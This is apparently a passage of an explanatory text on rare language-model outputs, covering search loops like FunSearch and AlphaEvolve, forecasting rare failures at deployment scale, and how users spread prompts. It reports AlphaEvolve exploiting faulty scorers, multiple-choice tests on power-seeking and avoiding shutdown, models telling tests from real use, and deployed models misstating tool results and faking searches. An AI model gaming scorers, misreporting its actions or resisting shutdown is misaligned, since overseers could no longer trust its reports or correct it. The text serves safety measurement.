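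The model writes a function that gives each point a priority, rather than the list of points itself. A fixed program that people wrote in advance then goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that breaks no rule, so a bad function produces a small cap set but not an invalid one. The score is the size of the set, so it is exact and gives partial credit.

FunSearch stores the functions with their scores in a database. For each new prompt it picks two, favoring high scores, and the model writes a similar function, which is added to the database. Because the prompt changes, the model samples from a different base distribution in every round, even though its weights stay fixed. A function that the model would almost never write from the original prompt may be a small and fairly likely change to one already in the new prompt.

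In the earlier example of a passage copied into the prompt, the user supplied the bits that made it likely. In FunSearch, the scorer supplies them, and the limit grows with each round as in blockwise best-of-n. If a simplified version of the loop draws 100 programs per round and puts the best one into the next prompt, 20 rounds can add up to 133 bits. Choosing once among the same 2,000 programs adds at most 11. (The comparison for the 133 bits is a loop that passes on a random program in each round.)

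FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search 140 times, and only four runs reached 512. At that rate, a team would need about 100 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and a team that tried once would probably have concluded that the method couldn't reach 512.

The researchers also tested what the feedback contributes on a related problem. The goal was to find a complete "admissible set", a smaller object from which mathematicians derive bounds for large cap sets. With feedback, two of five runs succeeded, with about two million programs each. None of the five control runs succeeded when the model received only the original prompt every time, which amounts to best-of-n with $n$ in the millions.

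All five runs of two million samples failed, so by the rule of three, the probability of success per sample from the original prompt is below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. This is one of the few direct limits on how likely a generator was to produce a discovery. The failures are only weak evidence that feedback helped, because the full system had two successes in about ten million programs, and plain sampling at that rate would produce none 13% of the time. The set sizes are better evidence, because the runs without feedback also ended with clearly smaller sets on average.

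The language model proposed much better changes than random editing did. When the researchers replaced it with random edits, none of the more than 50 million resulting programs produced a nearly complete set, even though the researchers had tuned the edits with knowledge of some of FunSearch's best programs, which favored the random edits. In five runs, StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, produced large sets but never a complete one.

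FunSearch produced other results consistently. One task was to write a rule for packing items as they arrive into as few bins as possible. All ten runs produced rules that beat the two standard ones, with an average of 0.44% excess bins compared with about 4% for the standard rules.

Searching among programs also changed which solutions were likely to be found. In a search for a smaller admissible set, three of five runs found a complete one. All three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of complete sets are. Symmetric sets take less code to describe, so a model's short programs can generate them often even though they are rare among all solutions.

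### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the successor to FunSearch, uses the same loop with stronger models. It edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch wrote functions of 10 to 20 lines, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its prompts contain earlier programs, their scores and often background material on the problem.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. These are shares of problems, so they don't show how often a single run succeeds. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting since Volker Strassen's method of 1969.

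The drop from millions of samples to thousands suggests that better models make good programs more likely, but the two counts measure different things. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain that AlphaEvolve's programs are usually search algorithms themselves. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and may test millions of candidates. A few thousand samples from the model can therefore lead to tests of billions of candidate constructions, most of which no language model proposed.

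Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, and one of their experiments shows how much a hint can change the odds of finding a good construction. They asked for small Nikodym sets. For every point in a finite grid, a Nikodym set contains nearly all of some line through that point. For a plane over a field of $q$ elements, where $q$ is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve first found only sets with about $q^2 - O(q \log q)$ points. The researchers then ran it again and told it that about $q^2 - q^{3/2}$ points were possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets smaller by a multiple of $q^{3/2}$, and eventually reached the stated size.

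With $q = 10{,}000$ (a round number, not a valid field size), $q^{3/2}$ is a million points, while $q \log q$ is about 92,000. One sentence from an expert led to this improvement, which a whole run of selection had not found. The researchers also found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. If an account of a discovery leaves out the prompt, readers can't tell how much more likely the user had already made it.

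The choice of model mattered less on an easy problem than on a hard one. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one to reach similar results on the easy problem, an inequality about how much a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. On the hard problem, which involved Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in its scorers, as expected from the earlier section on best-of-n. Some scorers could check a condition such as "this function is never negative" only at a finite number of points, and the search found functions that met the condition at those points but not elsewhere. The problem is worse than in best-of-n because a program that exploits a fault goes back into the prompt, and the model then writes more programs like it.

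Researchers have since used the approach on other problems. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* reports combinatorial structures that AlphaEvolve found for proofs in complexity theory. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to look for tables of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming a forbidden pattern.

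### Plain sampling as a control

The FunSearch experiments included a comparison with simple sampling, which developers of such systems have rarely made. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made that comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. They gave each of three methods $20 of model use per problem and the same prompts, which contained little expert knowledge. The first method was best-of-n. The second added earlier programs to the prompt, chosen at random from those that had run without errors, regardless of score. The third was ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve.

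The table gives four of the nine problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's results only for reference, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. The kissing number is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size.

| Problem | Better if | Best-of-n | Random earlier programs in prompt | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
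| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |

Best-of-n matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the method with random earlier programs did so on six. On the uncertainty inequality, best-of-n matched AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human record, so ordinary sampling from this model was enough to reach that result. On the kissing number, none of the $20 runs came close to 593.

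For the uncertainty inequality, restating the problem could achieve more than improving the search. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget, better than the previous human record of 0.3523. This answer had a probability of exactly zero in the original formulation, as a word does after truncation removes it.

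Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, define a discovery in terms close to those used here, as an output with a low probability under the generator and a high reward. They argue that ordinary evolutionary search tends to get stuck on likely variations of one good idea. Their method picks the next program $x'$ for the prompt at random from a batch, with a weight of

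$$\frac{R(x')^\beta}{p(x' \mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $p(x' \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $x'$ when $x$ is in the prompt. If two programs are equally good and the model was a thousand times less likely to write one of them, that one is a thousand times more likely to go into the next prompt.

One of their tests, writing regular expressions, falls almost exactly in the range of the running example. Regular expressions are short patterns that accept some strings (such as valid email addresses) and reject others. The researchers chose 20 patterns that best-of-n found between 5% and 50% of the time, and gave every method 100,000 samples. If those rates are for all 100,000 samples, the base probabilities lie between about one in two million and one in 140,000. Their method succeeded almost twice as often as best-of-n.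 This gain is tiny compared with the theoretical limits for repeated selection, perhaps because the share of test strings that a pattern handles correctly is a poor measure of how close it is to the correct pattern.

The gain was larger for the kissing number. With 5,000 programs from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, best-of-n reached 348, adding random earlier programs to the prompt reached 566, and the new method reached 582. Having earlier constructions in the prompt helps because new ones build on them. Even so, Gideoni and Gal expect that no method that leaves the model's weights unchanged will be able to make a sufficiently improbable discovery.

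### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a language model helped settle a much more famous question, the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first.

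Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three variables. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he had used Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is only 216 characters long, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture*.

The counterexample is easy to check. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, notes that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes only tedious calculus to confirm. The map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with the proof assistant Isabelle. A scorer this reliable and easy to run could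 screen any number of proposals without a false positive, though it gives little partial credit to a map that nearly works.

The map is hard to find because it must satisfy far more conditions than it has free coefficients. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Their Jacobian determinant has 1,330, and all of these except the constant term must vanish. Tao (2026) uses a similar count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* to judge that such a polynomial is "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

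Tao's judgment is about trying coefficients blindly, but a language model doesn't propose them blindly. As an earlier section described, Llama models were some 200 orders of magnitude more likely than random draws to continue a new novel word for word. Claude Fable's knowledge of algebra could have raised the probability of the counterexample by a comparable amount, or by far less. Mathematicians have since explained the map in geometric terms, so there is a line of reasoning that leads to it. Judging how likely the model was to follow such a line requires knowing the number of attempts and the prompts that came before the successful one, rather than the difficulty of brute force.

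### Rare finds or likely ones?

Selection may have found outputs that the generator almost never produces, or training may have already made these discoveries fairly likely, so that people only needed to ask and check. The evidence favors the first explanation for the FunSearch admissible set, since ten million samples from the original prompt included no complete set. The uncertainty inequality fits the second explanation.

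Georgiev and colleagues' assessment lies between the two. They found AlphaEvolve best at constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent the time to find by combining standard ideas. One of its constructions, for sets that contain a line in every direction of a four-dimensional grid, matched a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the grid. The model may have been likely to propose each idea separately but unlikely to propose them all together. With feedback, it can add the ideas one at a time, so a result that was very improbable from the first prompt can become quite likely by the last.

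The most useful data would come from running the same model on the original prompt, without feedback, for as many samples as the discovery took. Suppose a search loop finds a record-setting program after 5,000 samples. If each sample from the original prompt had a one in 1,000 chance of being a program that good, 5,000 independent samples would contain at least one 99.3% of the time. If the chance per sample were one in a billion, the chance of finding one in 5,000 samples would be one in 200,000. One control run is enough to separate these two cases, though it couldn't distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

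The control has to use the model that made the discovery. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends before AlphaEvolve's results came out, so these models can't have memorized the answers. But AlphaEvolve used the older Gemini 2.0, for which the same results may have been much rarer. A later model may also have the published discovery in its training data, which would make the result look easier to find than it was. Researchers would have to repeat the control on earlier versions of the model to find out which stage of training made a result likely. The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds rests on the same comparison.

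Developers could also publish the probability that the model assigned to the winning program, but this figure is easy to misread because modern models reason at length before they write an answer. Gideoni and Gal use the probability of the program given the reasoning that came before it. Suppose a model produces the key idea once in a million attempts and then writes the same program half the time. The program's overall probability is one in two million, but its probability given the reasoning is one half. The second figure may be good enough for steering a search, but as a measure of rarity it would make nearly every discovery look likely. Averaging over many fresh attempts at the reasoning would give a better estimate, but almost none of those attempts would contain an idea that rare.

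## Forecasting rare outputs across billions of deployed queries

FunSearch went through about two million programs in each run of its search for admissible sets. ChatGPT answers that many messages in a little over a minute. Nobody selects among those answers, but at that rate even outputs with tiny probabilities occur regularly. Their number can be estimated by multiplying the base probability by the deployment volume, the number of responses a deployed model produces over a stated period. The volume is fairly well known, but the probability is much harder to estimate because it varies from query to query and can change after release.

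### The scale of use

In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, about 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, so the average user sent about 25 messages a week. Samaa TV reported that OpenAI gave a higher figure in August 2025, more than three billion messages a day across all versions of ChatGPT. The figures may differ because the study behind the United Nations University article left out business and education accounts.

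OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each still sent 25 messages a week, the total would be about 4.3 billion messages a day. At that rate, a trillion responses would take less than eight months, compared with 400 days at the 2025 rate.

Chat is only part of the volume, because other companies' software also uses OpenAI's models. In 2026 OpenAI put this traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute, up from the 6 billion reported at its developer conference (OpenAI, 2025). The 2026 rate is about 22 trillion tokens a day. If each message and its answer took 1,000 tokens, 2.5 billion chat messages would come to 2.5 trillion. But software often sends long documents for the model to read, so the number of responses can't be worked out from the number of tokens.

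### Expected counts for the running example

Suppose one ChatGPT message in a thousand is relevant, meaning it could get a response in the running example's class. The class might be dangerously wrong doses, in which case the relevant messages would be questions about medicines. Suppose also that each response to a relevant message has a one-in-a-million chance of being in that class.

| Responses | Relevant ones | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
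|---|---|---|---|
| Test of 1,000 random messages | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |
| Test of 1,000 relevant messages | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| One day of use | 2.5 million | 2.5 | 92% |
| One year of use | 913 million | 913 | practically certain |

Testing only relevant messages makes each test message a thousand times more likely to produce a case, but a test of 1,000 messages would still almost surely find none. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with a probability of up to 0.3% per relevant message, or 7,500 cases a day across 2.5 million relevant messages.

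Daily counts also vary by chance. If the average is 2.5 cases a day, about one day in twelve has no cases and about one in nine has five or more. A developer who saw no cases on Monday and five on Tuesday would have little reason to think the model had changed.

### Why the average rate is not enough

An earlier section compared a behavior that each of a million prompts produces with probability one in a million and a behavior that only one of those prompts produces, but produces every time. If users picked independently and uniformly among the prompts, the daily counts would follow the same distribution in both cases. Real users don't pick that way. A program might send the one failing prompt every minute, causing 1,440 failures a day until somebody turns it off. When the risk is spread evenly, the expected count depends only on total traffic, so failures are much easier to forecast.

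The concentrated failure is easier to fix. Anyone who reports it can attach the prompt, an engineer can reproduce the failure on the first try, and blocking that prompt eliminates it. With an evenly spread failure, the engineer would need about a million tries to see the same output again and might well dismiss the report as a misunderstanding. Blocking the reported prompt would remove only a millionth of the risk, so the developer would have to retrain the model or filter its outputs instead.

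Most real behaviors fall between these extremes, so a forecast needs the distribution of elicitation probabilities across queries, above all its upper end.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast that upper end from a small test. It works even if the test produces no failures, because the elicitation probabilities of queries that the model nearly always refuses are much more informative than a list of refusals.

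They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries, roughly the success rate of the best attack anyone has tried. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once. Its formula is in the first section.

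All three depend on the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for $Q(1{,}000)$, but $Q(100{,}000)$ has to be extrapolated. Jones and colleagues call their procedure for doing this the Gumbel-tail method.

It starts by measuring the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query and converting it to a score:

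$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score, and scores can take any value, so extending a straight line through them never produces a probability above 1. The next step is to rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. For the ten highest scores, one fits a straight line to the logarithm of that share $S$:

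$$\ln S = a\psi + b$$

Setting $S$ to $1/n$ and solving for $\psi$ gives the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability. Since $a$ is negative, one can write $\beta = -1/a$ and combine the steps into a power law, with a constant $K$ that depends on the fit:

$$-\ln Q(n) = K\,n^{-\beta}$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ therefore shrinks the logarithm of the probability by the same factor. Suppose a test finds that one query in 100 exceeds $10^{-9}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and is forecast to lose a third of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in $n$.

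| Queries | Level that one query exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-9}$ | test |
| 1,000 | $10^{-6}$ | test |
| 10,000 | $10^{-4}$ | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 million | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 billion | 30% | forecast |

In this example the aggregate risk is much higher than the worst-query risk. The same curve implies an average elicitation probability of about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$, which gives a 12% chance of at least one failure in a million queries and 74% in ten million. Most of that average comes from queries rarer than one in 10,000, which a test of 1,000 queries would usually miss. A developer who averaged the probabilities measured in the test would typically get about $10^{-9}$, a hundred times too low.

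The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding $x$ is

$$1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right)$$

where $\mu$ sets its position and $\beta$ its spread. For large $x$ the inner exponential is tiny, so this is nearly equal to $e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, whose logarithm falls in a straight line as $x$ rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computation used. That is a reason to try it, but it doesn't prove that elicitation probabilities behave this way, so the method stands or falls with its experimental record.

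### Tests on misuse and power-seeking

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the harmful information. They removed queries that contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. They tested four Claude models, two of which had not yet been trained to refuse.

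Most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed with a single run of the model per query and no sampling. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, so ordinary queries largely determined its forecast for extreme ones.

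Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimating the risk is the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, so if two methods are equally inaccurate, the one that tends to overestimate is preferable.

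Some forecasts were very far off. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Larger tests reduced the average error for forecasts at 10,000 queries, from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

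The method's advantage was greatest for behavior frequency. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of six, while the baseline was off by a factor of several thousand. A forecast that slightly underestimates the highest probabilities can make exceeding a threshold such as 50% look almost impossible, and therefore vastly underestimate how many queries exceed it. For aggregate risk with up to 500,000 queries, the method's error was 1.3 orders of magnitude and the baseline's was 2.5.

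A specific sentence is only one of many responses that give the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. They looked only at cases where no query in a first small test had produced the word in at least 50% of its responses. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of three for forecasts that used the highest probability in the test. When a query later passed 50%, the method had predicted it 75% of the time. These behaviors were far more common than one in a million, since a few hundred samples per query can't measure probabilities below about one in a few hundred.

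The power-seeking tests involved no attacker. Companies that build on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which is a standing instruction, for example to act as a patient medical assistant. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, covering 21 fields and 15 tones, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Of these questions, 41 were about gaining power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. In one, the model had to choose between resisting and accepting a temporary shutdown for an update.

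Forecasts of the highest probability of the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The difference was smaller, at 14 points against 18, in the cases that matter most to a developer, where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. When the researchers averaged results over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. The researchers acknowledge that a multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

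They also suggest using such forecasts to allocate effort in attack testing. A tester with a fixed budget could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, while always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

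### When deployed queries differ from test queries

The main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Their forecast therefore doesn't account for attackers changing their queries when the first ones fail, or for users giving a new model tasks that its predecessor couldn't do. Suppose one relevant query in a million uses a trick that is absent from the test and causes a failure half the time. The 2.5 million relevant queries a day in the running example would include 2.5 that use the trick, producing 1.25 extra failures a day, a 50% increase. A curve fitted to the ten highest test scores could not have predicted these extra failures.

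Forecasting for real volumes also requires a much longer extrapolation than any the researchers checked. Their largest deployments were at most a few thousand times the size of the test, while 2.5 billion queries is 2.5 million times as many as 1,000. The slope is estimated from only ten points, and small errors in it can change the forecast substantially. If the exponent in the table above shrank by a fifth at each step instead of a third, the forecast for a billion queries would be about 3% rather than 30%.

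Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small trial release, and repeating the forecast during deployment as new data come in. This would reduce the mismatch between the test queries and those of ordinary users, but it would help less with attackers, who adapt to whatever the developer has fixed.

### Rates from real traffic

Few developers have published how often rare events occur in their products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users show signs of severe distress. The table converts its estimates into counts, using 800 million weekly users and 2.5 billion messages a day.

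| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Users a week | Share of messages | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

The counts can't be added up, because some users show more than one sign and appear in more than one row. They also depend on the detector's accuracy, since false alarms can again outnumber real cases, as OpenAI acknowledges. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce the 0.01% in the first row.

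These rates measure how often relevant messages occur, like the one in a thousand in the running example. Estimating the number of failures also requires the chance that a response to such a message is harmful. OpenAI reported that an update had cut undesired responses in these areas by 65% to 80%, but did not report the original rate. The new model met the company's standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the remaining 9% should not be applied to all 1.25 million daily messages. If the real failure rate were 1%, there would be 12,500 undesired responses a day, and at one in 10,000 there would be 125.

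### Predicting a model's failures before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct figures. To predict such rates before a new model's release, the OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of responses showing each kind served as the forecast.

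After the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, they ran the same checks on about 700,000 real conversations. The table gives the rates for seven of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 responses. The last column gives the number of cases the actual rate would produce in 2.5 billion responses, about a day's worth.

| Behavior | Forecast | Actual | Cases in 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 8.1 million |
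| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 5.2 million |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 2.8 million |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 880,000 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 130,000 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 115,000 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 92,500 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched for something. The counts indicate scale rather than an exact total, because the rates cover only OpenAI's slower "Thinking" models and users who let the company use their data. The rates also exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files.

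Most forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Sets of difficult prompts, a more common kind of safety test, did so in seven.

Overall, however, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as its predecessor. The simulation came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on the 11 behaviors that changed most, coming closer for eight of them. Accuracy on those behaviors is more useful, since predicting an unchanged rate doesn't require a simulation, but a single release is thin evidence of this advantage.

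The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. In the last column, that is the difference between about 43,000 cases and 880,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. Changes in what people asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the traffic came from ordinary users over a few months, so this result may not hold for attackers or new uses.

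Another problem with ordinary test sets is that models can often distinguish them from real use and may behave differently as a result. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's conversations, but a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 was a tolerable substitute, with an average error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

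One agent task can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites, which gives the agent many chances to fail. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a task of 300 actions has a 0.03% chance of at least one. Agents are also harder to simulate, because there are so many actions and an unreleased model shouldn't try them out on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the results of the actions. At first, a third model picked the simulated transcript as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code and records of earlier actions.

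The running example is much rarer than any behavior in the table. A sample of 700,000 responses contains an average of 0.7 cases of a one-in-a-million output. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehavior that appeared at least ten times. They calculated that the audit could then rule out new kinds with a rate above 0.00286%, or 20 expected cases in the sample. A failure just below that limit would occur over 70,000 times in 2.5 billion responses. A simulation of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in importance sampling. Another option would be to measure elicitation probabilities on real conversations and extrapolate from the highest ones, as Jones and colleagues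 do.

### Volume without a scorer

Heavy use doesn't change the base distribution, so the amplification of every output is exactly 1. In the running example, the service has a 92% chance of at least one failure on any given day, but a particular user who sends 25 messages a week has about a one-in-800,000 chance of getting one in a year. Best-of-n with the same 2.5 million relevant samples and a perfect scorer would also succeed 92% of the time, but it would deliver the result to the person who wanted it. In deployment, the 2.5 cases expected each day reach users by chance.

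A valuable output that appears only rarely in deployment is usually lost. Suppose students ask a model for help with a hard problem 2.5 million times a day, and one answer in a million contains a new and correct proof. Two or three students a day would receive the proof, most likely without recognizing it as a discovery. The model would produce it hundreds of times a year without adding to mathematical knowledge.

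A harmful output can cause harm without anyone recognizing it, like the wrong dose in an earlier section. An agent's command can delete files before anyone has read it. High query volume therefore produces rare accidents much more reliably than rare discoveries, which someone has to recognize before they are useful.

Developers can add a scorer after the fact by running a monitor over the traffic. If the monitor caught every real case but also flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would raise 250,000 false alarms a day across all 2.5 billion responses. Checking only the relevant responses would reduce that to 250, which a small team could review. Without a monitor, developers depend on user reports. If users noticed and reported one failure in a hundred, developers would receive about nine reports in a year with more than 900 failures.

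## How users select and spread rare chatbot outputs

People post screenshots of strange or impressive chatbot answers, vote on other people's posts and copy the prompts behind them. Together they act as a scorer that the developer didn't build. A rare output can become widely known through a shared screenshot, and easy to obtain if the prompt is shared too.

### From a lucky response to a shared prompt

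If a million people each get ten responses, an average of ten of those ten million responses will belong to the class with a base probability of one in a million. If each person who gets one has a 10% chance of noticing and posting it, there is a 63% chance of at least one post.

Suppose the post is a screenshot and a million people see it. The model's probabilities haven't changed, so each viewer still has a one-in-a-million chance of getting such an output from their next message. But if the post includes a prompt that produces the output half the time, the output becomes 500,000 times as likely for anyone who uses that prompt. If 100,000 people paste it, they get about 50,000 cases, compared with the ten that chance alone produced.

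The first user may simply have been lucky, though. Suppose that half of all cases come from special prompts, which make up a millionth of all messages and work half the time. The other half come from ordinary prompts, which produce the output about once in two million responses. Half of the posted prompts are then useless to anyone who copies them. A few retries reveal which kind a prompt is. If ten people paste a special prompt, there is only a one in 1,024 chance that all ten fail, whereas with an ordinary prompt all ten almost certainly fail. People who reply that a prompt worked for them are therefore helping to estimate its elicitation probability, and prompts that pass this test are more likely to spread. (A good prompt may still fail for others if the post leaves out earlier messages or account settings that shaped the response.)

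Some sites published prompts along with outputs. ShareGPT, now closed, published whole conversations and encouraged people to post their "wildest ChatGPT conversations" (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025, *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*).

### A ceiling of 23 bits

Suppose a million users each keep the best of ten responses, and a community then keeps the best of those million, or one response in ten million overall. By the n-fold limit, this selection can make an output at most ten million times as likely, which is about 23 bits. If everyone ranks the one-in-a-million class highest, the community almost certainly ends up with a member of it. For a class with a base probability of one in a billion, the chance is only 1%.

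Real communities select less strongly, because people's judgments differ and nobody compares most of the outputs. The table shows how quickly the limit falls. In the rows with unrelated tastes, each person's choice among ten responses does not select for the qualities the community looks for.

| Individual tastes | Responses the community compares | Largest amplification | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
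| Same as the community's | All million | 10 million | 23 |
| Unrelated to the community's | All million | 1 million | 20 |
| Same as the community's | 100 chosen at random | 1,000 | 10 |
| Unrelated to the community's | 100 chosen at random | 100 | 7 |

Users post chatbot responses selectively, which helps the best ones surface. If users agree on what is extraordinary and post only that, a hundred posts drawn from ten million responses may well include the best one. But a post's popularity also depends on its timing and on who happens to see it first, so the best post may not spread the most.

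Posting figures can make the selection look stronger than it is. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analyzed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit, with a median of 107 posts a day. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.5 billion messages a day, that is one post for every 23 million messages, or more than 24 bits of selection. But most of those messages were never candidates for posting. Someone who asks for a recipe usually doesn't intend to post the answer, and many of the posts are questions or complaints. An estimate of selection should count only the responses that someone would have posted if they had been good enough.

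The 23-bit limit applies to a single round of selection. Each further round can add more bits when people start from a popular prompt, change it and post the versions that work better. FunSearch similarly put its best programs into the next prompt.

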